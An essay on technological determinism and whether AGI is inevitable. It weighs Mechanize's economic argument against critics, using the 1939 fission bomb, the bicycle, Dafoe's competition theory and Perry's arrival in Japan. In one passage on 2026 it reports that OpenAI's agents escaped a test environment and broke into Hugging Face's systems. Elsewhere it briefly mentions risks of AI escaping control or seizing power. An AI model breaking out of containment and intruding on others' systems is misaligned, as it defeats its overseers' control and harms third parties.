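# Technological determinism and the claim that AGI is inevitable

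## What it means to call AGI inevitable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Several of the world's richest companies are trying to build it, and many of the people who build, fund or fear it believe it will come regardless of what anyone decides. Others think that belief is false, and some think it is a sales pitch. Their disagreement is part of a broader argument, more than a century old, about whether societies choose their technologies.

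At one end of the debate, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate entire jobs, write in *The future of AI is already written* that, to a first approximation, "the future course of civilization has already been fixed". At the other end, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies political communication, writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". Karpf was answering a different essay, by the head of the AI company Anthropic, but the two claims seem to contradict each other directly. Both rest on incentives. The Mechanize founders treat economic incentives as forces that everyone must follow, while Karpf thinks regulation creates incentives and can change them.

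The Mechanize view is a form of technological determinism, a term that covers two claims. The first is that technology develops by a logic of its own, largely beyond human choice. The second is that technology shapes society more than the reverse. A person can accept one without the other, for instance by believing that AGI would overturn the labour market but that governments are free to forbid it. Only the first claim is at issue here.

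### Five claims under one word

It is less clear than it looks that Karpf and the Mechanize founders disagree about the same thing. People use "inevitable" for at least five claims:

1. AGI is possible.
2. Someone will build it some day, if research continues.
3. Someone will build it soon.
4. Someone will build it even if any one company or country abstains.
5. No collective effort could prevent, delay or shape it.

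The weakest claim is that AGI is possible. A mile-high tower is possible too, and nobody has built one. A stronger claim is that someone will build AGI some day if research continues. This adds that researchers will find a workable route and that somebody will want to follow it to the end, but the research could still stop. Anyone who says AGI will come soon, say within five years, is also predicting that the research won't stop before then, because the money, the chips and the legal permission will last that long.

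Whether one actor's abstention would matter does not depend on when AGI arrives. AGI could be a century away and have a dozen would-be builders, or two years away and depend on a single company with enough computing power. The claim that no collective effort could stop AGI is stronger, because it implies that no single actor could stop it either, but it also leaves the date open. It groups together delaying AGI, preventing it permanently and influencing how it is built, which are not equally difficult. Delaying a technology is easier than preventing it for good, and governments might influence who builds AGI and under what safeguards even if they could not delay it at all. Barnett and colleagues do not make the full claim. They accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, but deny that anyone can forgo a really valuable one for ever.

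Much of the confusion comes from using evidence for one claim to support another. In arguing that full automation is inevitable, Barnett and colleagues start from the premise that a machine could in principle perform any task, which bears on whether AGI is possible and no further. They also list inventions that two people made independently at about the same time. The lawyers of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. That is good evidence that the telephone did not need Bell. It is no evidence about what a ban on telephones would have done, because nobody tried one. (The Mechanize founders do have separate evidence on bans, from the printing press to encryption software.)

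Politicians also treat a reason against pausing alone as a reason against pausing at all. "We can't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). If he is right about China, at least one builder would keep working during an American pause, which supports the claim that one party's abstention would not stop AGI. But his reason for not pausing would disappear if China agreed to a joint pause.

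Rapid progress is probably the most common evidence offered for the inevitability of AGI, but it bears on how soon AGI might arrive, not on whether it must. AI can advance quickly because people choose to invest heavily in it.

### The fission bomb in early 1939

The atomic bomb is a good test of the five claims because everyone knows it was built, and historians know in some detail what the physicists expected beforehand. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Germany, found that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus. The news reached New York in January 1939.

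A bomb was possible only if a splitting nucleus released enough new neutrons to split others and keep a chain reaction going, and in January 1939 nobody had measured this. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had worried about chain reactions since 1933, wanted to assume the worst and keep the work secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" When asked to explain, he said a chain reaction was a remote possibility and put the chance at 10 per cent, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. By mid-March, physicists at Columbia and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had both detected the neutrons. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) recounts that the Columbia group estimated about two per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which made a chain reaction look only barely possible.

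The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, then visiting the United States, strongly doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion. Bohr (1956) remembered it differently in *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956*, a letter to the German physicist Werner Heisenberg. He wrote that once it was clear that slow neutrons split only the rare form of uranium, uranium-235, it was obvious that separating out that form would yield a bomb. His memory may be unreliable after 17 years, but both accounts can be true if he thought a bomb was possible in principle and did not believe that anyone could carry out the separation.

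The experts of 1939 mostly doubted that an atomic bomb would be built soon, or ever. Joliot's team thought a bomb was many years off, if it ever came. Weart judges that they were quite right about the bomb they had in mind, which used tons of natural uranium. The two designs that worked needed either separated uranium-235 or plutonium, which nobody had yet discovered, and the key ideas for both came only in the spring of 1940. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, when Bohr went home to Denmark in 1939, six years before the bombing of Hiroshima, he did not expect an explosive use of fission soon.

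These were the best-informed people in the world, and their forecast was reasonable but wrong. When the bomb arrived depended on more than physics. President Roosevelt created a Uranium Committee in October 1939, but it made little progress at first, which the Nuclear Museum attributes to poor funding and scientists' doubts that a weapon was feasible. If those problems had lasted, the bomb would have come later.

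If either Paris or Columbia had abstained, someone would still have made the neutron measurement, since the two groups got the result within weeks of each other. But fewer groups were working on the problem than physicists supposed. Fermi wrote to Joliot that every nuclear physics laboratory was probably working on fission, and the French believed much the same, but Weart found that only the French group and Fermi's were doing this kind of experiment. The case that someone else would have built the bomb is weaker still. Germany had a programme, whose first meeting Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* dates to 16 September 1939, but it never produced a weapon. By the end of the war only the United States had done so, with British help. The matching neutron results do not show that a second country would have finished the bomb by 1945.

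Collective effort also came closer to working than the usual account suggests. In the spring of 1939, Szilard and a few friends proposed that physicists outside the dictatorships keep submitting papers to journals to establish who was first, but that the journals withhold publication and laboratories share the results privately. Leading British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and even Bohr went along. The French were the main holdouts. They disliked secrecy on principle, feared that others would publish first, needed the credit to raise money, and doubted that private copies would stay out of German hands. They also thought the proposal was the private project of two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight.

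Anyone who believed in inevitability could have cited that refusal as proof, yet little more than a year later the physicists' self-censorship was fairly complete. The example has limits, because Szilard's circle wanted to keep the bomb from Hitler, and nobody in 1939 organised an attempt to keep it out of the world altogether. The prediction that someone would build the bomb soon came true, but that doesn't show the bomb was inevitable, because the claim that no collective effort could have prevented it was never tested.

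### Determinism, fatalism and forecasts

Determinism, in the general philosophical sense, is the view that earlier causes fix every event, including human choices. Fatalism is the view that an outcome will come about whatever people choose. A determinist about AGI can say that companies will build it because competition will lead them to choose to. On that view, the outcome depends on their choices, and different laws, prices or beliefs would produce different choices. A fatalist has to say that AGI would come even if the companies chose not to build it, which is very hard to believe because building it takes thousands of engineers and a vast data centre.

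Barnett and colleagues write like fatalists when they say that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now", but their reasons are determinist. Economic incentives work only through the people who respond to them, so the charitable reading is that the incentives are too strong for enough people to resist for long. That is a prediction about human behaviour. It may well be right, but it depends on evidence about what people do under pressure, and calling the future "fixed" adds nothing to that evidence.

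The other distinction is between a forecast, which predicts what will happen given what people will probably do, and a claim of necessity, which holds that it will happen whatever they could do. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, makes a forecast. He has "a strong expectation" that, if development continues along its current path, the current speed of progress could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He then writes that everyone needs "to make a conscious choice on how to proceed", and names coordinated slowing as one of the options.

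Someone could put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 95 per cent and still hold that the United States and China could prevent it by agreement. The remaining 5 per cent might even be the chance that they do. Waiting until 2030 will show whether AGI arrives by then, but testing the claim that it is inevitable requires evidence about cases where people did try to stop something.

### The statements of 2026 that AGI has arrived

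Some people say AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also said "I think we're there", but left others to judge for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Within days Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Huang had made the same announcement in March, then called the milestone senseless in August (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*).

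Whether they are right depends heavily on how AGI is defined. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI has also used the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, objected to both in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society rewards, and "smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

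Walsh's test would be a decisive objection to a definition that required AI to match *all* human abilities, but it is a much weaker objection to one that requires *most*. On the definition used here, the case for AGI's arrival is serious. Astra operates ordinary software much as a person does, and within the week OpenAI announced that a still stronger, unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. The case is not conclusive, however, because OpenAI also reported that its research agents still relied on people. According to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

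If Brockman and Huang are right, then AGI was possible, somebody built it, and in 2023 it was coming soon. The remaining two claims would be no better established than before, because AGI would have arrived without any group of governments seriously trying to stop it.

Nobody can prevent something that already exists, so people who accept that AGI is here now argue about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and about the self-improving systems that might produce it. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that same week, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The label AGI may matter less than it once did because, according to Pachocki, an AI can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, without matching all of them.

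All five claims can also be made about superintelligence, where even "possible" and "soon" are still predictions. On whether anyone can stop development, OpenAI maintains that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Earlier in 2026 it paused parts of its frontier development after its own agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

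## The dispute over determinism among scholars of technology

When companies began trying to build AGI, scholars of technology had been arguing for decades about whether anyone controls what gets invented. Most early writers thought nobody does. Later scholars argued that these writers had reached that view by studying history in too little detail, and "determinist" became almost an insult. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later worked at Google DeepMind, made the most useful attempt to rescue the idea.

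### Technology out of control

In the 1950s, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the bleakest account. He wrote about *la technique*, his term for every rational method of getting the most efficient result, including bureaucracy and propaganda as well as machines. Ellul thought that once people can measure which of two methods works better, they no longer really choose between them, any more than they choose whether four is greater than three. In his view, a minister or factory owner still formally makes the decision, but anyone who picked the worse method would have to justify it to a society that accepts only efficiency as a reason.

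Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, gave a less mystical account of the idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He argued that societies drift because they adopt one technology after another without knowing where each will lead, and then adjust their goals to suit the tools they have. In his view, people make all of these decisions and machines have no wills of their own, but nobody directs the overall course.

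Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill, society with the industrial capitalist. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) asked whether the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill. He believed that it did, and that technology advances along "one and only one grand avenue", so no society could reach nuclear power before it had mastered electricity.

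His evidence was fairly thin, as he admitted. Inventors often arrive at the same thing at the same time, big leaps are rare (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500), and many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years. His explanation of why technology should develop in a particular order is better. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but it was a toy. A useful one needs large iron cylinders cast to a decent tolerance, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble getting a piston to fit. Building one therefore required a machine-tool industry as well as knowledge of steam.

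This argument is persuasive about the order in which technologies develop, but it doesn't show that AGI is inevitable, because even if the order is fixed, people may not take the next step. Heilbroner claimed a fixed sequence only for societies interested in developing the technology at all. His example was interchangeable parts, which manufacturers tried in France and then independently in England. The idea failed in both countries because there was no demand from the government or the market, and succeeded in America, where labour was expensive and the government paid.

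Even the mills Marx wrote about were the subject of political struggle. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, cited work by the historian Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because a central water-mill made it easier to extract dues. Heilbroner called determinism a problem of a particular epoch, in which capitalism had released technical change but the public means of controlling it were still rudimentary, so on his view a society could outgrow it.

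### How the bicycle got its shape

By the 1980s, scholars in science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how science, technology and society shape one another, were examining inventions in detail. They found people arguing about what to build, rather than an autonomous force. Their view, called social constructivism, is that social groups, interests and choices decide which technologies exist and what form they take. Its standard example is the bicycle.

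The usual bicycle of the 1870s was the penny-farthing, then called the Ordinary. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel meant more speed, and the rider sat high enough to be badly hurt in a fall. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, argued that later designs only appear in hindsight to have progressed steadily towards the modern bicycle. Manufacturers sold several safer variants of the high-wheeler, among them the Facile of 1879, and cyclists at the time saw these as serious rivals. Harry Lawson's Bicyclette, which looks like the ancestor of today's bicycle, was a commercial failure.

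Pinch and Bijker explained why some bicycle designs survived by asking which groups cared about the bicycle and what each thought was wrong with it. One group could want to keep a feature that another wanted to remove. The danger of riding the high-wheeled Ordinary was part of its appeal to athletic young men, while women were not supposed to ride one. In 1885 a magazine told a young woman that riding was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church. Some people hated bicycles and threw stones at the riders or pushed sticks into the wheels.

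The air-filled tyre helped to settle the bicycle's design. John Boyd Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of teaching notes on the case, few people liked it. It was ugly and awkward to engineer, and sporting cyclists didn't care about vibration. Racers took it up when it turned out to be faster, so a cure for vibration became an answer to their demand for speed. Pinch and Bijker use the term "closure" for what happens when groups stop arguing because each regards its problem as solved. Advertisers can sometimes bring closure about by announcing that a problem has gone away. Low wheels suited the women and older men, air tyres suited the racers, and by 1898 people took the resulting machine for granted as "the" bicycle.

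So the design of the bicycle was unsettled for a long time, and different groups could have produced a different one. There was much less doubt that bicycles of some kind would exist, because only the stone-throwers wanted none, and they lost. The tyre is also a problem for constructivists, because it was faster on the track whatever anyone thought of it, and a racer who refused to use it would lose to one who did. A constructivist can answer that speed mattered only because influential groups had decided that a bicycle was for going fast. That is true, but once they had decided this, a serious racer had very little choice about using the tyre.

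Winner attacked the constructivists on other grounds in a 1993 essay. He asked who decides which groups are relevant, and what happens to people who will live with a technology but had no voice in designing it. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, made this a criticism of method. A constructivist finds the relevant groups by asking known participants who else was involved, then asking those people, and so on. Participants may never mention a group that was shut out at the start. The approach also treats the groups as roughly equal in power, so it has trouble explaining why one of them wins. When Bijker returned to the bicycle in 1995, he gave manufacturers and Parliament a larger role, which suggests that the first list of groups had been too short.

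Winner still had doubts about who is in control, but he argued that a technology can be a choice for the people who design it and a fact of life for everyone else. This applies rather well to AGI. Executives, engineers and investors at a handful of companies decide what to build next. A bus driver has no part in that decision, so to the driver it looks much the same as an inevitable development.

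### Momentum, and three meanings of determinism

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, thought that each side was right about a different stage in a technology's development. While a system is young, outsiders can influence it fairly easily. As it grows, it acquires expensive equipment, trained specialists, suppliers, and organisations whose survival depends on it, and by then it shapes society more than society shapes it. Hughes called this momentum. One of his examples was the dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama, which the US government began during the First World War to power the production of nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the dam was ready. Nobody was willing to abandon it half-built, so people looked for another use for it, and it eventually became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power and development scheme of the 1930s.

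Hughes thought that momentum makes a large system much harder to redirect than it would have been earlier, but does not make its course inevitable. In his view, strong enough pressure from several directions could still change it, as when the oil crisis and new regulations changed the cars that American manufacturers built in the 1970s. If he was right, AI was easiest to redirect before the industry had spent enormous sums on data centres.

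By then, scholars were using "determinism" for several different worries. Bruce Bimber, a political scientist, separated three of them in an essay in Smith's collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994). In the normative sense, which fits Ellul, technology seems to run itself because people have accepted efficiency as the test of every decision, though in principle they could stop. In the unintended consequences sense, which is closer to Winner, nobody is really in control because nobody can foresee where a technology will lead. In the nomological sense, meaning "according to law", the laws of nature and existing technology allow only one future, whatever people want. Bimber thought that only the nomological sense deserved the name of technological determinism, since the other two trace the outcome to human values or human ignorance.

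People who say that AGI will come whatever anyone decides are making the nomological claim. They can hardly mean unintended consequences, because companies are building AGI on purpose. Yet their reasons, such as the incentives the Mechanize founders cite, are mostly about how people behave, which is much closer to Ellul's view. To support the nomological claim, they would need to explain why people can't behave differently.

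### Dafoe's answer: competition

Dafoe tried to supply that explanation. He had started his doctorate at Cornell, in a department well known for constructivism, hoping to explain long-run trends in technology. He heard there that determinism was a straw man that no serious person defended. In a 2015 paper, he argued that scholars had come to use the term to dismiss other people's claims and almost never to describe their own.

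The paper treats determinism as a family of claims that give technology more independence, or more power over society, than constructivists tend to accept. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Dafoe described several of these claims. The easiest to accept is that people can build their politics into objects. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Hughes's momentum and Winner's drift are also among the claims. The most ambitious concern patterns across centuries, such as growth in the amount of energy civilisations can use.

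Dafoe noticed that scholars' conclusions tend to depend on the scale at which they work. Those who study particular workshops and meetings are usually constructivists, while those who study centuries are closer to determinism. He thinks both can be right. He explained this to Wiblin with an analogy in which one group of scientists attributes waves to the wind and another attributes them to stones thrown into the water. A third person has noticed that the water rises when the Moon is overhead, but cannot say why. The first two groups would be wrong to dismiss this observation just because they have never seen the Moon touch the water.

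The analogy shows that a large-scale pattern can be real without a known cause, but not that any particular pattern in history is real. The Moon theory also became much more convincing once Newton explained it with gravity. Dafoe accepts that he needs a similar explanation and proposes competition, in a theory he calls military-economic adaptationism.

In Dafoe's account, every group is at first free to ignore a new technology. Then one group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed, and its neighbours have to adopt it too or gradually lose trade, territory or independence to that group. Eventually, most of the surviving societies are ones that adopted the technology, whether or not anyone wanted this result. Opponents of determinism had said that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through".

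Open war is rare, so most of the pressure on governments has to come from anticipating it. Dafoe compares this with aircraft design, in which engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel to find its flaws without crashing a plane. Governments likewise reform because they can imagine losing. This makes the theory more realistic but also harder to test, since a government that adopts a weapon in response to a dangerous rival looks the same as one that adopts it because its generals are obsessed with rivals. Dafoe concedes that someone could credit the ideology instead of the competition, so he looked for a case in which the outside pressure was unmistakable.

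### Perry in Japan

Dafoe found his example in Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early 17th century, kept foreign contact to a minimum and preserved a social order with the samurai at the top. Guns had been common in the wars before their rule. Dafoe says the regime brought the gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. That overstates the loss, since Japanese craftsmen went on making matchlocks and farmers used them to scare animals off their crops. But Japan did stop developing firearms while European armies kept improving theirs, and it did so for about 200 years without serious military consequences.

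In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan with steamships and orders to open the country to trade. By Dafoe's account, Perry demonstrated his guns and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He promised to return for an answer with more ships. Japan signed a treaty in 1854. After some 15 years of upheaval, the Meiji Restoration of 1868 brought in a government determined to learn everything it could from the West. In *The effects of the unequal treaties on normative, economic and institutional changes*, Atsumi and Bernhofen (2011) also trace Japan's transformation to the treaties that followed Perry's arrival, and judge that the country had caught up with the Western powers by the eve of the First World War.

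Japan's case illustrates Dafoe's argument very well. A society turned away from a useful technology and kept to that choice for generations, until outsiders who had made the opposite choice took the option away. The argument is weaker on timing. China faced much the same threat from Western navies, and faced it earlier, but its economy did not change fundamentally until about three decades after the Meiji Restoration. China suffered for the delay, partly in its war with Japan in 1894–95, but competition did not determine when or how it responded.

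A bigger limit on applying the story to AGI is that Perry's steamships already existed. Japan shows what can happen to one country that holds back while others go ahead, so it supports the claim that a single party's abstention won't keep a technology out of the world. It can't show what would have happened if every naval power had agreed not to build steamships, because none of them tried. Dafoe's mechanism also explains how a technology spreads better than it explains why somebody first builds it. The explanation for building the first AGI would have to rest almost entirely on anticipation, with companies and governments building it because each expects another to get there first.

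### Whether talk of inevitability takes away people's choices

Critics of determinism have always objected to it on political as well as historical grounds. Taylor Dotson (2015), an STS scholar, describes its antidemocratic slant as well recognised in the field, and studies how people come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable. Some critics now make the same complaint about AGI, which they regard as a sociotechnical imaginary, a vision of the future that powerful institutions promote. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested to Dafoe that the constructivists may have been frustrated with people who adopt harmful technologies and then say they had no choice, and wanted to tell them that they were responsible.

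Dafoe agreed that this was the constructivist position, and that people now argue that calling AGI inevitable deprives citizens of the power to imagine anything else. He answered that giving people "a naive model of what's possible" doesn't help them. Some systems resist change, and a campaigner who doesn't know this may spend years on a reform that competition will reverse, when the same effort elsewhere would have had a lasting effect.

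This reply is fair, since people who wrongly believe they can stop something will waste their effort. But people can also wrongly believe they can't stop it, and so never try. This second mistake is harder to notice because a campaign that nobody started leaves no record, unlike one that failed. Whether anyone should call AGI inevitable therefore still depends on evidence of how strong the pressure is in this particular case.

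### When the mechanism should fail

Dafoe's theory is more useful than Ellul's here because it implies conditions under which it should fail. If a technology gives its owners little advantage, competition doesn't force their neighbours to adopt it, and they can ignore it indefinitely. Even a real advantage may take a long time to matter. Dafoe cites Hughes's history of British electricity, in which local power stations suited the country's preference for local control and survived until the cost became excessive. (He dates the change to the Second World War, but in 1926 Parliament had already set up a board to build a national grid.) AGI would presumably give its owners a very large advantage if they could control it, but if they could not, declining to build it might be no handicap.

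Rivals also have to be close enough to pose a serious threat. Wiblin pointed out that Japan, as an island, could afford to fall behind in a way that a people on the Asian steppe could not. Wiblin also doubted that fear of invasion shapes housing policy in Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours. Dafoe granted that military competition has declined greatly, but he thinks that warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence governments. They plainly do in AI, where American officials talk constantly about China.

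The last condition is agreement. If all the serious rivals give up a technology together, and each can tell whether the others are cheating, no one falls behind by abstaining. Tokugawa Japan had something like this within its borders. The shoguns had ended the wars between the great lords, so no lord needed better guns to survive. But the arrangement could not restrain the US Navy. Dafoe does not rule out such coordination for AI. He told Wiblin that a globally coordinated humanity could use AI only where and to the extent that it was safe, even if researchers had only partly solved the problem of making it do what people intend.

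## The view that AGI will be built whatever anyone decides

Dafoe accepts that all the serious rivals might hold back together, but Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, did not. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". The Singularity was his term for the point at which something more intelligent than humans starts to drive progress. He thought that work towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

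Vinge's reason was that advances in automation bring such large competitive advantages, both economic and military, that a law against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This is the strongest form of the view, and it doesn't rely on fate. A government can believe that superhuman AI endangers everyone and still fund it, because it thinks a rival having it alone would be worse and can't be sure that the rival will abstain. If every government shared this fear, development might even speed up. But the argument also requires that no agreement could remove the suspicion between rivals, which Vinge asserted without arguing for it.

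### From Vinge to effective accelerationism

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists think the transformation is certain, and weak ones think it is likely. Their example of a weak transformationalist is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made his prediction conditional on current trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible, both of which he thought probable. They count Vinge and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the strong ones. Altman told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", a line that the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, traces to Robert Oppenheimer.

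Vinge doesn't fit neatly into the strong camp. In January 1983 he wrote flatly in Omni magazine that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own" (quoted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*). Ten years later he said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, but he also described how it might never happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers assumed, the computers of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and hardware might stop improving long before it caught up. So he was unsure whether superhuman machines were possible, but almost certain that people couldn't refuse them if they were. He also thought people could make the change less harmful by influencing how it began.

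The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his confidence on the historical record. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes a feedback loop in which people use each generation of tools to build the next, so progress accelerates. Kurzweil argued that any one method eventually stops improving, but another replaces it. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 could buy for 49 machines, beginning with the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Silicon chips were the fifth method on the curve, and he expected them to stop shrinking by 2019 and another method to replace them.

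The curve continued through two world wars and the Depression, so it evidently didn't depend on any one firm or government. But everyone wanted the price to fall and nobody was trying to stop it, so the curve can't predict the effect of a ban. Neither can the S-shaped curve of Kurzweil's most persistent critic, Theodore Modis, who argues that growth under competition levels off. Modis's own forecasts have had mixed success. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at around 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92.

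Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, argued more modestly in *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009) that "if inventor X does not produce it, inventor Y will." His evidence was largely the many inventions that several people made independently. He admitted that proving this would require running history again. He also thought that only the general kind of invention is inevitable, not its specific form: "Telephones were inevitable, but the iPhone isn't."

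Kelly separated two meanings of "inevitable" in *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, on his blog The Technium. In the weak sense, somebody will sooner or later build one working example of almost anything. In the strong sense, the technology will spread no matter what billions of people choose. His example was the picture phone, which the German post office demonstrated in 1938. AT&T put it on sale after the 1964 World's Fair in New York and gave up about ten years later, after attracting at most about 500 subscribers. For AGI, the weak sense is enough to support the fear that a superintelligence will escape control, since that could happen with only one, but the prediction that AI will take over all jobs requires the strong sense.

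Effective accelerationism, an online movement that appeared in 2022, makes fewer such qualifications. Its manifesto declares that "this engine cannot be stopped", and Obsolete reports that its followers derive the inevitability of AGI from the second law of thermodynamics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), by two of the movement's pseudonymous writers, offers a "physics-first view" of its principles. But the second law, which says that the total disorder of an isolated system never decreases, gives that conclusion little support. The same law has applied on Mars for billions of years, and no technology has developed there.

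### The Mechanize argument in six steps

Barnett and colleagues leave out the thermodynamics and keep the economics. Their essay of October 2025 is the most complete recent statement of the view, and it comes down to six steps:

1. Technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order, soon after they become possible.
2. Humanity cannot permanently give up a technology whose advantages are large, quick and impossible to get any other way.
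3. AI that does whole jobs without people is such a technology.
4. So somebody will build it.
5. It will also do far more good than harm.
6. So people should hasten it.

To support the first step, they point out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found street grids, irrigation, tax officials and a standing army in a society that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, replies that the Aztecs also knew about the wheel but put it on children's toys and never used it for transport. This disagreement matters less than either side suggests, because even if inventions could come in any order, the second and third steps would still lead to the fourth, provided AGI is possible.

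The second step matters far more, and Barnett and colleagues limit it carefully. They exclude nuclear power because it has substitutes, and human cloning because its benefits would take decades or centuries to arrive. Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because a believer can say that any technology people build was decisive and any they give up was not.

He is only partly right. The theory does make a testableprediction about any powerful technology that has no substitutes and would bring benefits quickly, since anyone can judge those traits beforehand. It predicts that nobody will block such a technology permanently. But Barnett and colleagues allow for delay and don't say how long it can last, so they could describe any ban that is still working as a delay that hasn't ended yet.

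To support the third step, they point out that a person cleaning a room with a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm still has to be in the room. A robot that needs no person can be copied, so a thousand of them can clean a thousand rooms. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job. Drago hopes that AI which assists people can remain competitive, because it has more potential customers and so could improve faster, but he says he can't guarantee that his approach will work. When he wrote, assistants plainly worked better than autonomous agents. That advantage has since shrunk quickly, though OpenAI's research agents still often needed human help in September 2026.

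Barnett and colleagues also say any nation that declines to adopt AI will fall far behind the rest of the world. Like Perry's arrival in Japan, this shows the danger of abstaining alone. They don't discuss an agreement among nations to hold AI back, or whether anyone could detect cheating on it.

### Why "inevitable" does not mean "hurry"

Even if somebody will certainly build the technology, that doesn't mean anyone should hasten it. A town that knows the river will flood next spring would use the winter to raise the banks rather than open the sluices in autumn. Whether to hurry towards full automation depends on whether it will be good and whether waiting would make it better.

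Hurrying also makes sense only if people can still affect when AGI arrives. Barnett and colleagues accept this, since they write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable". Their essay opens by saying that the "only real choice" is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it, but their own point about barriers implies a third choice, which is to slow everybody down.

They recognise that speed needs a separate argument, and they argue that full automation would bring vast abundance, medical cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. But the only reason for delay they consider is the wish to keep human labour relevant, and they never ask whether more time would make the technology safer.

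Barnett answered that in an online discussion of the essay. He doesn't believe a pause would meaningfully reduce the chance that AI seizes power violently, and he thinks that chance is low enough to accept for the lives that faster progress could save. This is a real argument for hurrying, but it doesn't depend on AGI being inevitable. Someone who thinks the danger is greater, or that ten years of safety research would greatly reduce it, can accept the first four steps and still want to go as slowly as possible.

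The benefits are in dispute too. Drago points out that earlier in 2025 Barnett guessed there was roughly a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Barnett answers that people would live on investments, welfare and charity in a much richer economy. Drago thinks this would leave them dependent on the generosity of whoever controlled the machines. Barnett himself had warned that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, in which case AGI could leave them worse off.

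### Whether humanity could learn to act together

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who studies how people might gradually lose power to AI, objected to the second step. He thinks the Mechanize founders ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at coordinating. He grants that it isn't very coordinated now, but believes civilisation is becoming more deliberate, and a civilisation that could act on its intentions could choose among the technologies open to it. He describes a race between people building coordination tools and people building AI to make human labour worthless.

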